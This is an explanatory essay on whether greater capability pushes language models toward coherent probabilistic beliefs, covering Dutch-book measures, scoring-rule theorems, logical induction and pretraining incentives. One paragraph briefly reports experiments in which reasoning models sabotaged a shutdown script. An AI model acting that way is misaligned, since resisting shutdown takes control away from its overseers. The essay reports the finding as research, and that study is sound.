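# Does greater capability force AI systems to hold coherent beliefs?

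## What epistemic coherence means and how it is measured

Epistemic coherence is the degree to which a system's beliefs, as expressed in its answers, jointly obey logic and the rules of probability. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue text and answer questions) falls short of coherence when, for example, it gives a statement a 70% chance of being true in one conversation and gives the statement's negation a 50% chance in another. Exactly one of the two must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. Neither answer looks odd on its own, so someone who sees only one of the conversations can't detect the inconsistency.

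In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in separate chats how likely it was that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and how likely it was that it would not. The model answered 35% and 88%, which add up to 123% instead of 100%.

It is an open question whether such contradictions must disappear as AI systems become more capable. Capability here means how well a system does tasks that have right answers, measured by accuracy or benchmark scores. Model size is only a rough proxy for it. One view is that a system with contradictory beliefs cannot predict the world very well. Another is that contradictions between answers that nobody compares can last indefinitely, because training mostly rewards answers one at a time.

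### Beliefs that fit together

All-or-nothing beliefs, such as yes/no answers, are consistent if they could all be true at once. A model that answers yes to both "Is seven larger than two?" and "Is two at least as large as seven?" is inconsistent. A set of answers can be inconsistent even if every pair in it is consistent. Take "The meeting is on Monday or Tuesday", "It is not on Monday" and "It is not on Tuesday". Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot, so a test that checks only pairs will miss some contradictions.

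Other beliefs come in degrees. Philosophers call these degrees credences and write them as numbers from 0 to 1; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard account. A set of credences is coherent when some single probability distribution could produce all of them. Tests of AI systems mostly use four consequences of that requirement:

- Negation: credences in a statement and in its denial add up to 1. A model that gives rain tomorrow 0.7 should give no rain 0.3.
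- Conjunction: "rain and cold" cannot be more probable than "rain". The same goes for any event that contains another. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 80% to its controlling at least 75%, though the second cannot happen without the first.
- Total probability: a credence must equal the weighted average over the possible cases. Suppose a model has credence 0.6 that a news source is careful, and would give the source's report 0.9 if it is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Its credence in the report should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.
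- Updating on evidence: new information removes some possibilities and leaves the ratios among the rest alone. With three suspects at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an alibi for the last should move the others to 0.625 and 0.375.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the classic argument for these rules, which is based on betting, in the 1920s and 1930s. In this argument, a credence of 70% in a statement means that $70 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the statement is true. The model with credences of 70% and 50% would pay $70 and $50 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out, so it would lose $20 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti showed that credences allow a Dutch book exactly when they are incoherent.

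Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this result into a measurement. They treat a model's stated probabilities *p*ᵢ as prices and let an imaginary bettor choose stakes *b*ᵢ, positive or negative, whose absolute sizes sum to at most 1. A bet on an event earns *b*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) if the event happens and −*b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ if it does not. The score is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee, and it serves only to measure the size of a contradiction. For credences of 0.7 and 0.5 in a statement and its negation, the score is 0.1, which is also the distance to the nearest coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4. A score of zero shows coherence only on the events tested. Adding events can raise the score but never lower it, so a low score on a few simple questions is weak evidence of broader coherence.

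The calculation is a consistency check. It compares a system's answers to related questions and doesn't require knowing what actually happened.

### Coherent and wrong

Coherence requires a forecaster's answers to be consistent with one another, but it places almost no constraint on how accurate they are. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% and answers every related question accordingly. This forecaster is perfectly coherent, even if the prediction is wrong.

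Weak coherence checks are even easier to pass. A model that says yes to everything passes any test that repeats a question, but fails when asked the question's negation. A model that answers 50% to everything passes tests of repetition, rewording and negation, but fails when asked how likely each of three candidates is to win an election, because its probabilities add up to 150%.

The link from accuracy to coherence is stronger. A system that gave 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood would have to be coherent. Even without perfect accuracy, a theorem about scoring rules shows that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. Contradictory credences also guarantee some error. If a system gives the same statement credences of 0.7 and 0.5, and the true chance is *q*, the errors are |0.7 − *q*| and |*q* − 0.5|, which sum to at least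 0.2 for any value of *q*.

### Four measurements under one name

Researchers use "consistency" and "coherence" for at least four measurements, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

One form of coherence is stability across samples. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a model each of 175 questions 20 times and had a second model sort the replies into mutually incompatible positions. Their score is the entropy of the distribution of replies across positions, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of replies in position *k*. It is zero when all 20 replies are compatible and log 2 when they split evenly between two positions.

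Stability across rewordings means giving the same answer when the same question is worded differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the probability of "at least 1,000 deaths" from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 at 3%, but at 10% when Filbry and colleagues asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures".

Epistemic coherence, strictly speaking, is agreement among logically related answers, and it includes the four rules above. A model's context is all the text it has available when it produces an answer. Within-context coherence is agreement among statements in one conversation or document, where the context includes what the model has already said. Across-context coherence is agreement among answers from separate conversations, where no conversation is part of another's context. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the conjunction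 rule still applies when a model is asked about rain in one chat and about rain and cold in another, because both questions concern the same world.

The last measurement compares stated belief with action. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns an event a 60% probability and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which is worth taking at any probability above one third. Such a model's stated probabilities may obey the rules of probability and still not guide its actions. However, a refusal is hard to interpret because it could also reflect an aversion to betting, in models as in people.

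### What can pass for incoherence

Contradictory answers do not always come from contradictory beliefs. A model may interpret an ambiguous question differently from one sample to the next. Graham and colleagues describe experiments in which reasoning models had to solve a series of problems and also allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers made it clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage largely stopped.

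Consistency checks can have the same flaw. Filbry and colleagues treat "Will federal courts block the USPS mail-in ballot restrictions?" and "Will federal courts strike down the USPS mail-in ballot restrictions?" as one question in two wordings. The model Qwen-2.5-32B gave them probabilities of 70% and 60%, which the researchers counted as a violation. But a careful lawyer might well give the same numbers, because a court can block a rule for months without ever striking it down.

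Indifference is another source of false alarms. Models that must choose which country's citizens to save will name one, but the choice varies from sample to sample. Graham and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o took a neutral option every time it was offered one. The same problem can arise with beliefs as well as preferences. A model that must answer yes or no to "Is the number of stars in the Milky Way even?" will probably give both answers over many samples, even though it holds a steady credence of 0.5.

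Some apparent incoherence is sampling noise, which can be estimated by repeating the question and then subtracted. *Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) tests whether a model's credences obey the law of total probability by asking for each term in a separate call, and it puts some items in three wordings. For each of these items, it takes the gap between the model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other credences, averages the gap over the wordings, and squares the result. It then subtracts a third of the noise variance, the amount that noise would contribute on average to the squared mean of three gaps even if the model were coherent. The remainder measures persistent incoherence, meaning contradiction that averaging over rewordings and repeated samples does not remove.

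The correction can change the results considerably. In Potash's test, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6 percentage points near the middle of the scale. The persistent part of the gap was 0.11 for GLM, with an interval that reaches down to zero, and 0.28 for Gemini, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. The intervals overlap, so the difference between the two models is only suggestive, but there is much stronger evidence that Gemini's contradictions persist after averaging.

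The share of observed inconsistency that comes from noise seems to depend on the models and the set-up. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts in several wordings, then asked the identical question four times as a control. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large disagreements. Graham and colleagues put 20 factual questions in three framings each and found the reverse. Wherever answers varied appreciably, most of the variation was between repeated answers to the same framing. These results are compatible because Fluri and colleagues took the median of repeated runs, which removes much of the noise in advance, whereas most of the variation in Graham and colleagues' study came from models that narrow fine-tuning had made erratic.

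### When answers count as beliefs

Measuring the coherence of a model's beliefs assumes that it has beliefs, which is open to question. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for beliefs in patterns of internal activity that might mark a sentence as true or false. They set four conditions for calling such a pattern belief-like. Accuracy requires that the pattern mostly mark truths as true on topics where the model ought to know. Coherence requires that the markings be consistent with logic and probability, and that they stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the pattern work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires that the model draw on the pattern in producing its output, which an experimenter can test by altering the pattern and checking whether the answers change to match.

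Each condition comes in degrees, and none is enough alone. Coherence is too weak because a measure that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be almost as coherent as one that tracks "this is true". Accuracy on a narrow set of sentences is also not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined a method that used a model's internal activity to judge whether sentences were true. It was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at one time should relate to its beliefs at another.

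Smolin and Wilder take a more behavioural approach, in which "belief" is a useful word for a single hidden number inferred from some of a model's responses about a case, if that number predicts the model's other responses and decisions about the case. They also ask whether the belief belongs to the underlying model or to a single conversation whose reasoning has begun to diverge. The answer matters for coherence across contexts because, if every conversation were a separate believer, two conversations could disagree, as two people can, without either being irrational.

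Most studies of coherence test only a system's answers, and Andrews and Sarkar say these answers may not match any "true" beliefs. When answers are incoherent, either the underlying beliefs conflict or the answers misreport them. Either is a fault for someone who has to rely on the answers.

### Contradictions as evidence of error

Measuring coherence is mainly useful for questions whose answers people cannot check, because the outcome is years away or because the system knows more than they do. Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks for this situation. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and people can tell this without knowing anything about football. The check does not show which forecast is wrong. Passing it proves little,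 because a coherent error, meaning a false belief that agrees with the system's other beliefs, also passes.

How much we can rely on such checks depends on two claims. The first is that a system that gets better at prediction and reasoning must eventually stop contradicting itself. The second is that the errors that remain as models improve still show up as contradictions, so the checks stay informative.

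In an early test, Fluri and colleagues found that the share of strong violations fell from 52.6% with GPT-3.5-turbo to 10.9% with GPT-4 for negation, but only from 68.6% to 58.8% for Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. They concluded that more involved checks might keep exposing failures even in far better models. The comparison is shaky, though. The Bayes test had only 51 items, so the improvement amounts to five fewer strong violations. It also had a stricter standard. Because it scored violations by a square root, a gap of 4 percentage points in the implied chance of both events counted as strong, while the negation test required a gap of 20.

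The two claims are compatible up to a point. Contradictions might become rarer only because errors do, while a coherence check still catches the same share of the remaining errors. Or the remaining errors might increasingly be consistent with one another, which would make passing the check weaker evidence of accuracy. The number of contradictions could fall in either case, so distinguishing the two requires measuring coherence and accuracy on the same questions. Potash could do this because he could calculate the true probability for every item. With real forecasts, accuracy can be measured only after the event.

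## The mathematical case that accuracy brings coherence

The main mathematical reason to expect coherence from a good predictor is a theorem about the penalties used to grade forecasts. A common penalty is squared error. A forecaster who gives an event credence *p* receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. Suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.6. If they announce 0.6, their expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If they exaggerate and announce 0.65, it rises to 0.2425. Statisticians call a penalty a proper scoring rule when stating one's true credence gives the lowest expected penalty. Log loss, which developers use to train language models, is another proper scoring rule. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

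### A coherent rival that always scores better

De Finetti also showed that under squared error, incoherent forecasts always lose to some coherent alternative. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the same for every continuous proper scoring rule, where "continuous" means that a tiny change in a forecast never makes the penalty jump. They take a finite list of events, a credence for each, and the sum of the penalties. Their theorem has two halves:

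- If the credences are incoherent, some coherent set of credences has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
- If the credences are coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible outcome.

Suppose a model gives a statement A credence 0.7 and gives not-A credence 0.5. Its squared error is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if A is true and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if A is false. A model with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have an error of 0.32 if A is true and 0.72 if A is false, which is 0.02 lower in both cases.

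The theorem covers every kind of probabilistic incoherence, not just negation. Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast a 60% chance that Russia would reach the lower threshold of control in Donbass and an 80% chance that it would reach the higher one. Changing both numbers to 70% would lower the total penalty from 0.20 to 0.18 if Russia reaches both thresholds, from 1.00 to 0.98 if it reaches neither, and from 0.80 to 0.58 if it reaches only the lower one.

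The result depends on the scoring rule being proper. Under absolute error, the penalty is the distance between forecast and truth. Credences of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A then receive a total penalty of 0.8 if A is true and 1.2 if A is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 receive the same penalties, so absolute error does not penalize the contradiction in the first pair. The choice among proper rules matters much less. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) showed that the result holds even if the total penalty is not a sum of separate penalties, as long as it is proper and continuous. Michael Nielsen proved this independently.

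### The price of a contradiction

The size of the avoidable penalty is easy to work out for a statement and its negation. Let the credences be *p* and *q*, with *p* + *q* = 1 + *g*, so that *g* is the gap. The best repair lowers each credence by *g*/2. If A is true, the penalty changes from (1 − *p*)² + *q*² to (1 − *p* + *g*/2)² + (*q* − *g*/2)². Expanding the squares gives a change of

*g*(1 − *p* − *q*) + *g*²/2 = −*g*² + *g*²/2 = −*g*²/2.

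The same calculation gives −*g*²/2 if A is false. A gap of 0.2 therefore adds 0.02 to the penalty for inaccuracy, and a gap of 0.02 adds only 0.0002. Making a contradiction ten times smaller makes its penalty a hundred times smaller, so the incentive to remove it fades long before the contradiction is gone.

Log loss behaves much the same way in the middle of the scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures incoherence by the profit a trader could lock in against a forecaster under logarithmic scoring, which is the penalty the forecaster could have avoided. The profit is about 0.01 for credences of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.0001 for 0.5 and 0.51. Log loss penalizes the same gap more heavily near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but the paper's formula gives an avoidable penalty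 of about 0.057, more than five times as large.

### Why vanishing error forces coherence

The theorem compares an incoherent forecaster with a hypothetical rival. Simple geometry turns that comparison into a limit on how incoherent an accurate forecaster can be.

A forecaster's credences in A and not-A are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. For longer lists of statements, de Finetti showed that the coherent sets of credences are exactly the weighted averages of the possible truths. The correct probabilities, meaning the best ones the available evidence supports, must obey the rules of probability, so they are coherent. The distance from a forecaster's credences to the nearest coherent point therefore can't exceed their distance from the correct probabilities.

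Under squared error, the squared distance from the correct probabilities equals the forecaster's excess error, which is the amount by which its expected penalty exceeds that of someone who states the correct probabilities. For a statement and its negation, the squared distance from the coherent line is *g*²/2. Hence

*g*²/2 ≤ excess error.

A model with an excess error of 0.005 on such a pair cannot have a gap larger than 0.1. As the excess error goes to zero, the gap must go to zero too. This holds for any training method and any kind of system, provided both answers draw on the same evidence. A model that reads different documents in two conversations may be right to give inconsistent answers.

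The inequality also shows how much error a model can have without any contradiction. Suppose the correct probability of A is 0.3 and the model again assigns 0.7 to A and 0.5 to not-A. Its excess error is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. Repairing the contradiction changes the answers to 0.6 and 0.4, which removes 0.02 of this error. The other 0.18 remains even though the answers are now coherent, so no consistency check on the pair would detect it. If training could fix only one of these problems, moving the coherent estimate for A from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce the error nine times as much as making the two answers agree.

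Low average error means that contradictions must be small or rare, but it still allows a few large ones. For example, if the excess error averages 0.0002 across 10,000 pairs of questions, the model could have gaps of 0.2 on 100 of the pairs, provided that it has no excess error on the rest.

Benchmark scores constrain coherence even less. A multiple-choice benchmark usually checks only which option a model ranks highest. On two-option questions, a model that always gave the right option a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.5 would get a perfect score, even though its probabilities would be incoherent on every question because they add up to 1.2. The bound applies to the accuracy of the credences, which can improve much more slowly than the choice of answers.

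### Finding the better forecast

The theorem guarantees that a better set of credences exists, but it gives no reason to think that a given training process will find it. The better set could be any coherent list of numbers, whereas training can only reach answers the network can compute. Someone repairing the answers by hand would also have to notice which questions are related, and a system that handles each question in a separate conversation may never consider them together.

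Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to repair inconsistent forecasts directly. It takes a language model's forecast on a question, generates logically related questions, asks the model to forecast those too, and adjusts all the forecasts until they are consistent with one another. The adjusted forecasts did better on the kinds of consistency check that the procedure targeted, but not on other kinds, and they were no more accurate.

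This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the total penalty over all the questions in a set. When we change the probabilities of A and not-A from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 and A turns out true, the penalty on not-A falls from 0.25 to 0.16, but the penalty on A rises from 0.09 to 0.16, so someone who cares only about A is worse off. The repair helps on a particular question only if the answers to related questions carry useful information, and a model's answers to artificial questions generated on the spot may be mostly noise.

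### Questions that nobody scores

The choice of questions also limits the theorem. Philosophers use "agenda" to mean the set of statements on which someone has opinions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, 2011). If the scored agenda contains A but not its negation, a credence of 0.7 in A is coherent by itself, and the model can assign any credence to not-A without affecting its score.

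In practice a question is more likely to be rare than absent. Predd and colleagues allow a different scoring rule for each event, so we can give common questions more weight than rare ones. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ on the two answers, the avoidable penalty becomes *g*²*w*₁*w*₂/(*w*₁ + *w*₂). If A comes up a hundred times as often as not-A, the weights are 1 and 0.01, and the penalty for a gap of 0.2 is about 0.0004, compared with 0.02 when both weights are 1. Nearly all of the correction should then be made to the rare question's answer, which moves from 0.5 to about 0.30 while the common one barely changes. We should therefore expect the pressure towards coherence to be weakest on unusual questions, unless what the system learns from common questions carries over to them.

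### Coherence without accuracy, and accuracy without consistency

The theorem allows a coherent forecaster to be less accurate than an incoherent one. Suppose the true chance of A is 0.6. The model that assigns 0.7 to A and 0.5 to not-A has an expected penalty of 0.50, while a coherent model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.66. Only some coherent forecasts, such as 0.6 and 0.4, beat the incoherent model whether or not A is true. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that the more coherent of two AI systems is the more accurate one.

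For yes/no beliefs, however, pursuing accuracy can produce inconsistency. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, exactly one ticket will win. Suppose a model must either assert that a ticket will lose or decline to answer, for each ticket, and that it earns 1 point for a true assertion and loses 10 for a false one. Asserting that every ticket will lose earns 99 − 10 = 89 points for certain, while declining every time earns nothing. But together, the 100 assertions contradict the fact that one ticket will win.

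The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this kind of lottery to show that no dominance argument can establish consistency for yes/no beliefs in general. With *n* tickets, a reward of *R* for each truth and a penalty of *W* for each falsehood, no alternative beats the inconsistent set in every outcome if *W* is less than (*n* − 1)*R*. For a pair of contradictory statements, the argument works if the penalty exceeds the reward, because declining to answer both is always better than asserting both. The larger the inconsistent set, the larger the penalty must be for the argument to work.

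The corresponding credences, 0.99 that each ticket will lose, are coherent. A consistency check that forces yes/no answers on many uncertain statements can therefore produce contradictory answers even when nothing is wrong with the forecaster's credences.

### The cost of checking everything at once

Checking a statement's probability against its negation's takes one addition, but larger sets of statements are harder to check. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, and who has data showing that each gene occurs in 60% of patients. The hypothesis is consistent with the 60% figures for any two of the genes but not for all three, because it requires an average of at least two genes per patient and the data give an average of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

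Checking for such a conflict in general means searching for a probability distribution over possible worlds that yields all the stated credences. With *n* independent yes/no facts there are 2*ⁿ* possible worlds, so 300 facts give more worlds than there are atoms in the observable universe. Finger explains that if *k* credences are coherent, some distribution over at most *k* + 1 worlds produces them, so a computer can quickly verify coherence once it is given the right distribution. Finger also explains that finding that distribution is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Most computer scientists believe none exists. The difficulty remains even for some kinds of statements whose plain logical consistency is easy to check.

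The problem gets harder when the constraints can include products of probabilities, as a claim that two events are independent does. It is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) surveys these cases and others that involve causal claims.

These results concern the worst case of checking credences that somebody has already stated. Producing coherent credences can be much easier. A forecaster could keep a fixed list of 1,000 imagined futures and answer every question by counting the futures in which the event occurs. Its answers would be coherent for any event that it could correctly identify in each future, but it would give probability zero to anything that happens in none of them. If it instead imagined 1,000 fresh futures for each question, its credences in an even-odds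 event and in the event's negation would typically add up to about 2 percentage points more or less than 100%. Paleka and colleagues use a forecaster of this sort as a benchmark for how much inconsistency to attribute to noise.

The hardness results therefore show that no system with limited computing power can count on spotting every conflict among a large number of separately formed beliefs, but not that a capable system must be incoherent on everyday questions.

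### Coherence for reasoners who cannot work everything out

Full coherence is most demanding in mathematics. The definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. If it is, the rules of probability require a credence of 1 in that claim, the same as in 1 + 1 = 2, and if it isn't, they require a credence of 0. A person who hasn't computed the digit and sensibly says 10% is incoherent by this standard. The betting argument has the same flaw, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A bettor needs to know only one logical fact that the person does not to guarantee a profit against them.

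*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard that a computer program can meet. Like the betting argument, it treats a reasoner's credences as prices, but in a market that reopens every day. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A slow and reliable process publishes more and more proven theorems. Traders buy and sell in response to the prices, and each must choose its trades within a time limit that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the number of days.

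A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day makes 50 cents a day once the proof appears, and so exploits the market. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm combines a growing list of efficient traders into one large trader, giving each a budget and putting less weight on those later in the list. Every day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit. Since any successful trader would make the combined trader successful too, none of them can exploit the market.

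Such a reasoner's credences converge over time to fully coherent values. The proof shows that a trader could keep profiting from any lasting contradiction. For example, suppose two statements exclude each other, and the price of "one or the other" stays higher than the sum of their separate prices. A trader can then sell a share in "one or the other", buy a share in each statement, and repeat this every day for a profit. The prices must eventually change so that this trade is no longer profitable.

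Coherence in the limit would be a weak property on its own. A reasoner could be certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1 until the program finishes, and still be coherent in the end. Logical inductors do better on regular patterns. For example, if a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, a logical inductor learns to give the three possible outputs credences that add up to nearly 1, long before it can work out which output is correct. The same holds for any linear relationship among statements that an efficient program can list. This is good evidence that a reasoner of limited power can become coherent about questions it can't yet answer without fully solving the NP-complete problem.

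The logical induction criterion does not guarantee coherence by any particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one could take a logical inductor, set all its credences to zero on day 23, and still have a logical inductor. Traders would profit from that day's absurd prices, but only once, and a single limited profit does not count as exploitation. The same is true for any finite number of such days.

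There is also no general way to calculate how long the wait will be. Suppose a formula gave, for every provable statement and every confidence level below 100%, a day after which the statement's price would always stay above that level. Prices of unprovable statements settle below 100%, so comparing prices with the formula would eventually identify every statement that has no proof. Combined with a search for proofs, this would decide whether any given statement is provable, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed to be impossible.

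Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It also relies on traders who can bet on any combination of statements and repeatedly exploit the same contradictions. A real AI system will approach coherence in a similar way only if something in its training or reasoning penalizes contradictions as those traders do.

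## What next-token training rewards within and across texts

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text people wrote. Pretraining penalizes bad predictions using log loss, so the theorems linking accuracy to coherence apply to it. But they apply to forecasts of what comes next in a text, and forecasting what somebody will write about the world is different from forecasting what will happen in it.

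### The loss, term by term

Developers divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a training text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and it pays log loss on the token that really follows. For a text with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the loss is

loss(text) = −Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

and the total is a sum over all the training texts:

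*L* = loss(text 1) + loss(text 2) + loss(text 3) + …

Each term in the training loss depends on one token and what comes before it in the same text. Suppose the question "Is A true?" appears on one web page and "Is A false?" appears on another. The loss includes a penalty for each predicted answer, but no term depends on whether the two probabilities of "yes" add up to 1. The total penalty for contradictory answers is therefore the same as it would be if the questions were unrelated.

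Next-token training scores the parts of a single text together. By the chain rule of probability, the per-token losses add up to −log *p*(whole text), so a good predictor has to learn which statements tend to appear together. For example, a memo might open with "The meeting is on Monday" and close with "See you on Monday". A model that gives the final "Monday" a probability of 0.98 gets a penalty of 0.02, while a model that fails to use the opening line and gives it 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69.

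Even here, training penalizes bad predictions, not contradiction itself. When two people argue in a transcript, or a witness in a detective story changes her account, the contradiction is the likely continuation, so a model that predicted consistent statements instead would have a higher loss.

The online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains why the pressure within a text is stronger than the formula suggests. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, later positions use results computed at earlier ones. Training adjusts those earlier computations to be useful later, so a model may give up a little accuracy on one token to gain more on later tokens. The essay describes informal experiments on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), in which blocking this influence harmed performance more in larger models, but it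 gives no figures.

The essay also points out that the training text already exists, so a model's predictions during training don't affect what comes next. Pretraining therefore never scores a model on whether it agrees with its own earlier statements. If a finished model stays consistent with what it has just written, it is probably treating its own text as it would treat a human author's.

### Two audiences

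Suppose 90% of medical journal authors who take a position on a statement A assert it, while 20% of those on a forum for sceptical patients do. The predictor with the lowest expected loss assigns the assertion a probability of 0.9 in a journal and 0.2 on the forum.

If the model had to give the same number in both places, the best number would be the average, 0.55. The table gives the expected penalties in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.

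| Probability the model gives to an assertion of A | Loss in journals | Loss on the forum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in journals, 0.2 on the forum | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.55 in both | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 in both | 0.47 | 3.69 | 2.08 |

Consistency raises the loss by about 0.28 nats per answer. The last row describes a model that has inferred that A is true and gives that answer to every audience. Its average loss is five times that of the model that adapts its answers to each audience.

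This reverses the incentive in the theorem about scoring rules. A gap of 0.7 between two credences in A would increase a penalty that depended on whether A is true, but it reduces the penalty here, which depends on what authors write.

Greater capability can therefore make a model less consistent. A weak model that cannot tell a journal from a forum gives the same probability, 0.55, in both. As it learns to recognize where a text comes from, its answers move towards 0.9 in the journal and 0.2 in the forum. This incoherence is persistent, because averaging over repeated samples in each setting only measures the two probabilities more precisely.

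The more the audiences disagree, the more the loss favours separate answers. If 98% of journal authors and 94% of forum authors assert a statement, giving it a probability of 0.96 in both places raises the loss by only about 0.005 nats, a fiftieth of the increase in the earlier example. We should therefore expect pretraining to leave large contradictions on disputed questions, but few on capital cities or simple sums, where nearly everyone writes the same thing.

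The model that assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 is coherent in one sense. "This journal author will assert A" and "this forum author will assert A" are different events, so they can have different probabilities. If a text is equally likely to come from either source, the law of total probability requires the probability that its author will assert A to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. An ideal predictor would assign this probability, because its predictions all come from a single probability distribution over texts.

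The incoherence appears when a reader treats the answers as assertions about the world. The model then has credences of 0.9 and 0.2 in the same statement, and a bettor could sell the model a ticket on A for $90 and buy it back for $20. Even a perfect predictor of text would lose $70 this way, so minimizing pretraining loss doesn't make a model's assertions coherent.

### Coherent authors, incoherent answers

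A system can also contradict itself with only one audience, because of how it turns probabilities into answers. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein imagines a model that might express any of three views about two events, A and B, that cannot both happen. We can picture the views as belonging to three groups of authors.

| Share of authors | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
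|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Every author is coherent, but the model's answers are not if we ask the three questions in separate conversations and it always gives the most likely answer. It gives 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". The largest group determines the first two answers, but the two smaller groups agree on the third and together outnumber the largest.

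Goldstein concludes that next-word predictors can never be ideally rational. In practice, the problem arises only when the model is really uncertain about which number comes next, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one view avoids it. Averaging the answers also helps, because the means of 21%, 25% and 46% are consistent with each other. Averaging would not help with the journal and the forum, whose averages conflict.

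Goldstein also grants that the problem can disappear within one conversation. Once the text contains 30% for A and 40% for B, a strong model can infer that only 70% fits. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the context, which may have coherent beliefs while a conversation lasts, from the agent of the model, which would need them across all conversations.

### Simulated speakers

One popular explanation of this pattern is that a language model simulates speakers. On this view, the model resembles a set of physical laws more than a person. It can generate many characters with different beliefs, just as the same physics can produce many different events, but it has no beliefs of its own.

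*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this idea for base models, which have been through pretraining only. It describes such a model as maintaining a distribution of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user tells the model to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes/no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the model produces answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then has the model generate that reply again, it sometimes names a different object that also fits every earlier answer.

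Shanahan and colleagues note that an easy fix is to have the model write the object down in text that the user cannot see. The model can then stay consistent with the note. But the commitment is in the text, so it does not carry over to a new conversation without the note.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. Let *c* be the conversation so far, *u* the next utterance and *z* the speaker's state, including beliefs, goals and emotions. The distribution that pretraining aims at is

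*p*(*u* | *c*) = ∫ *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *c*) d*z*.

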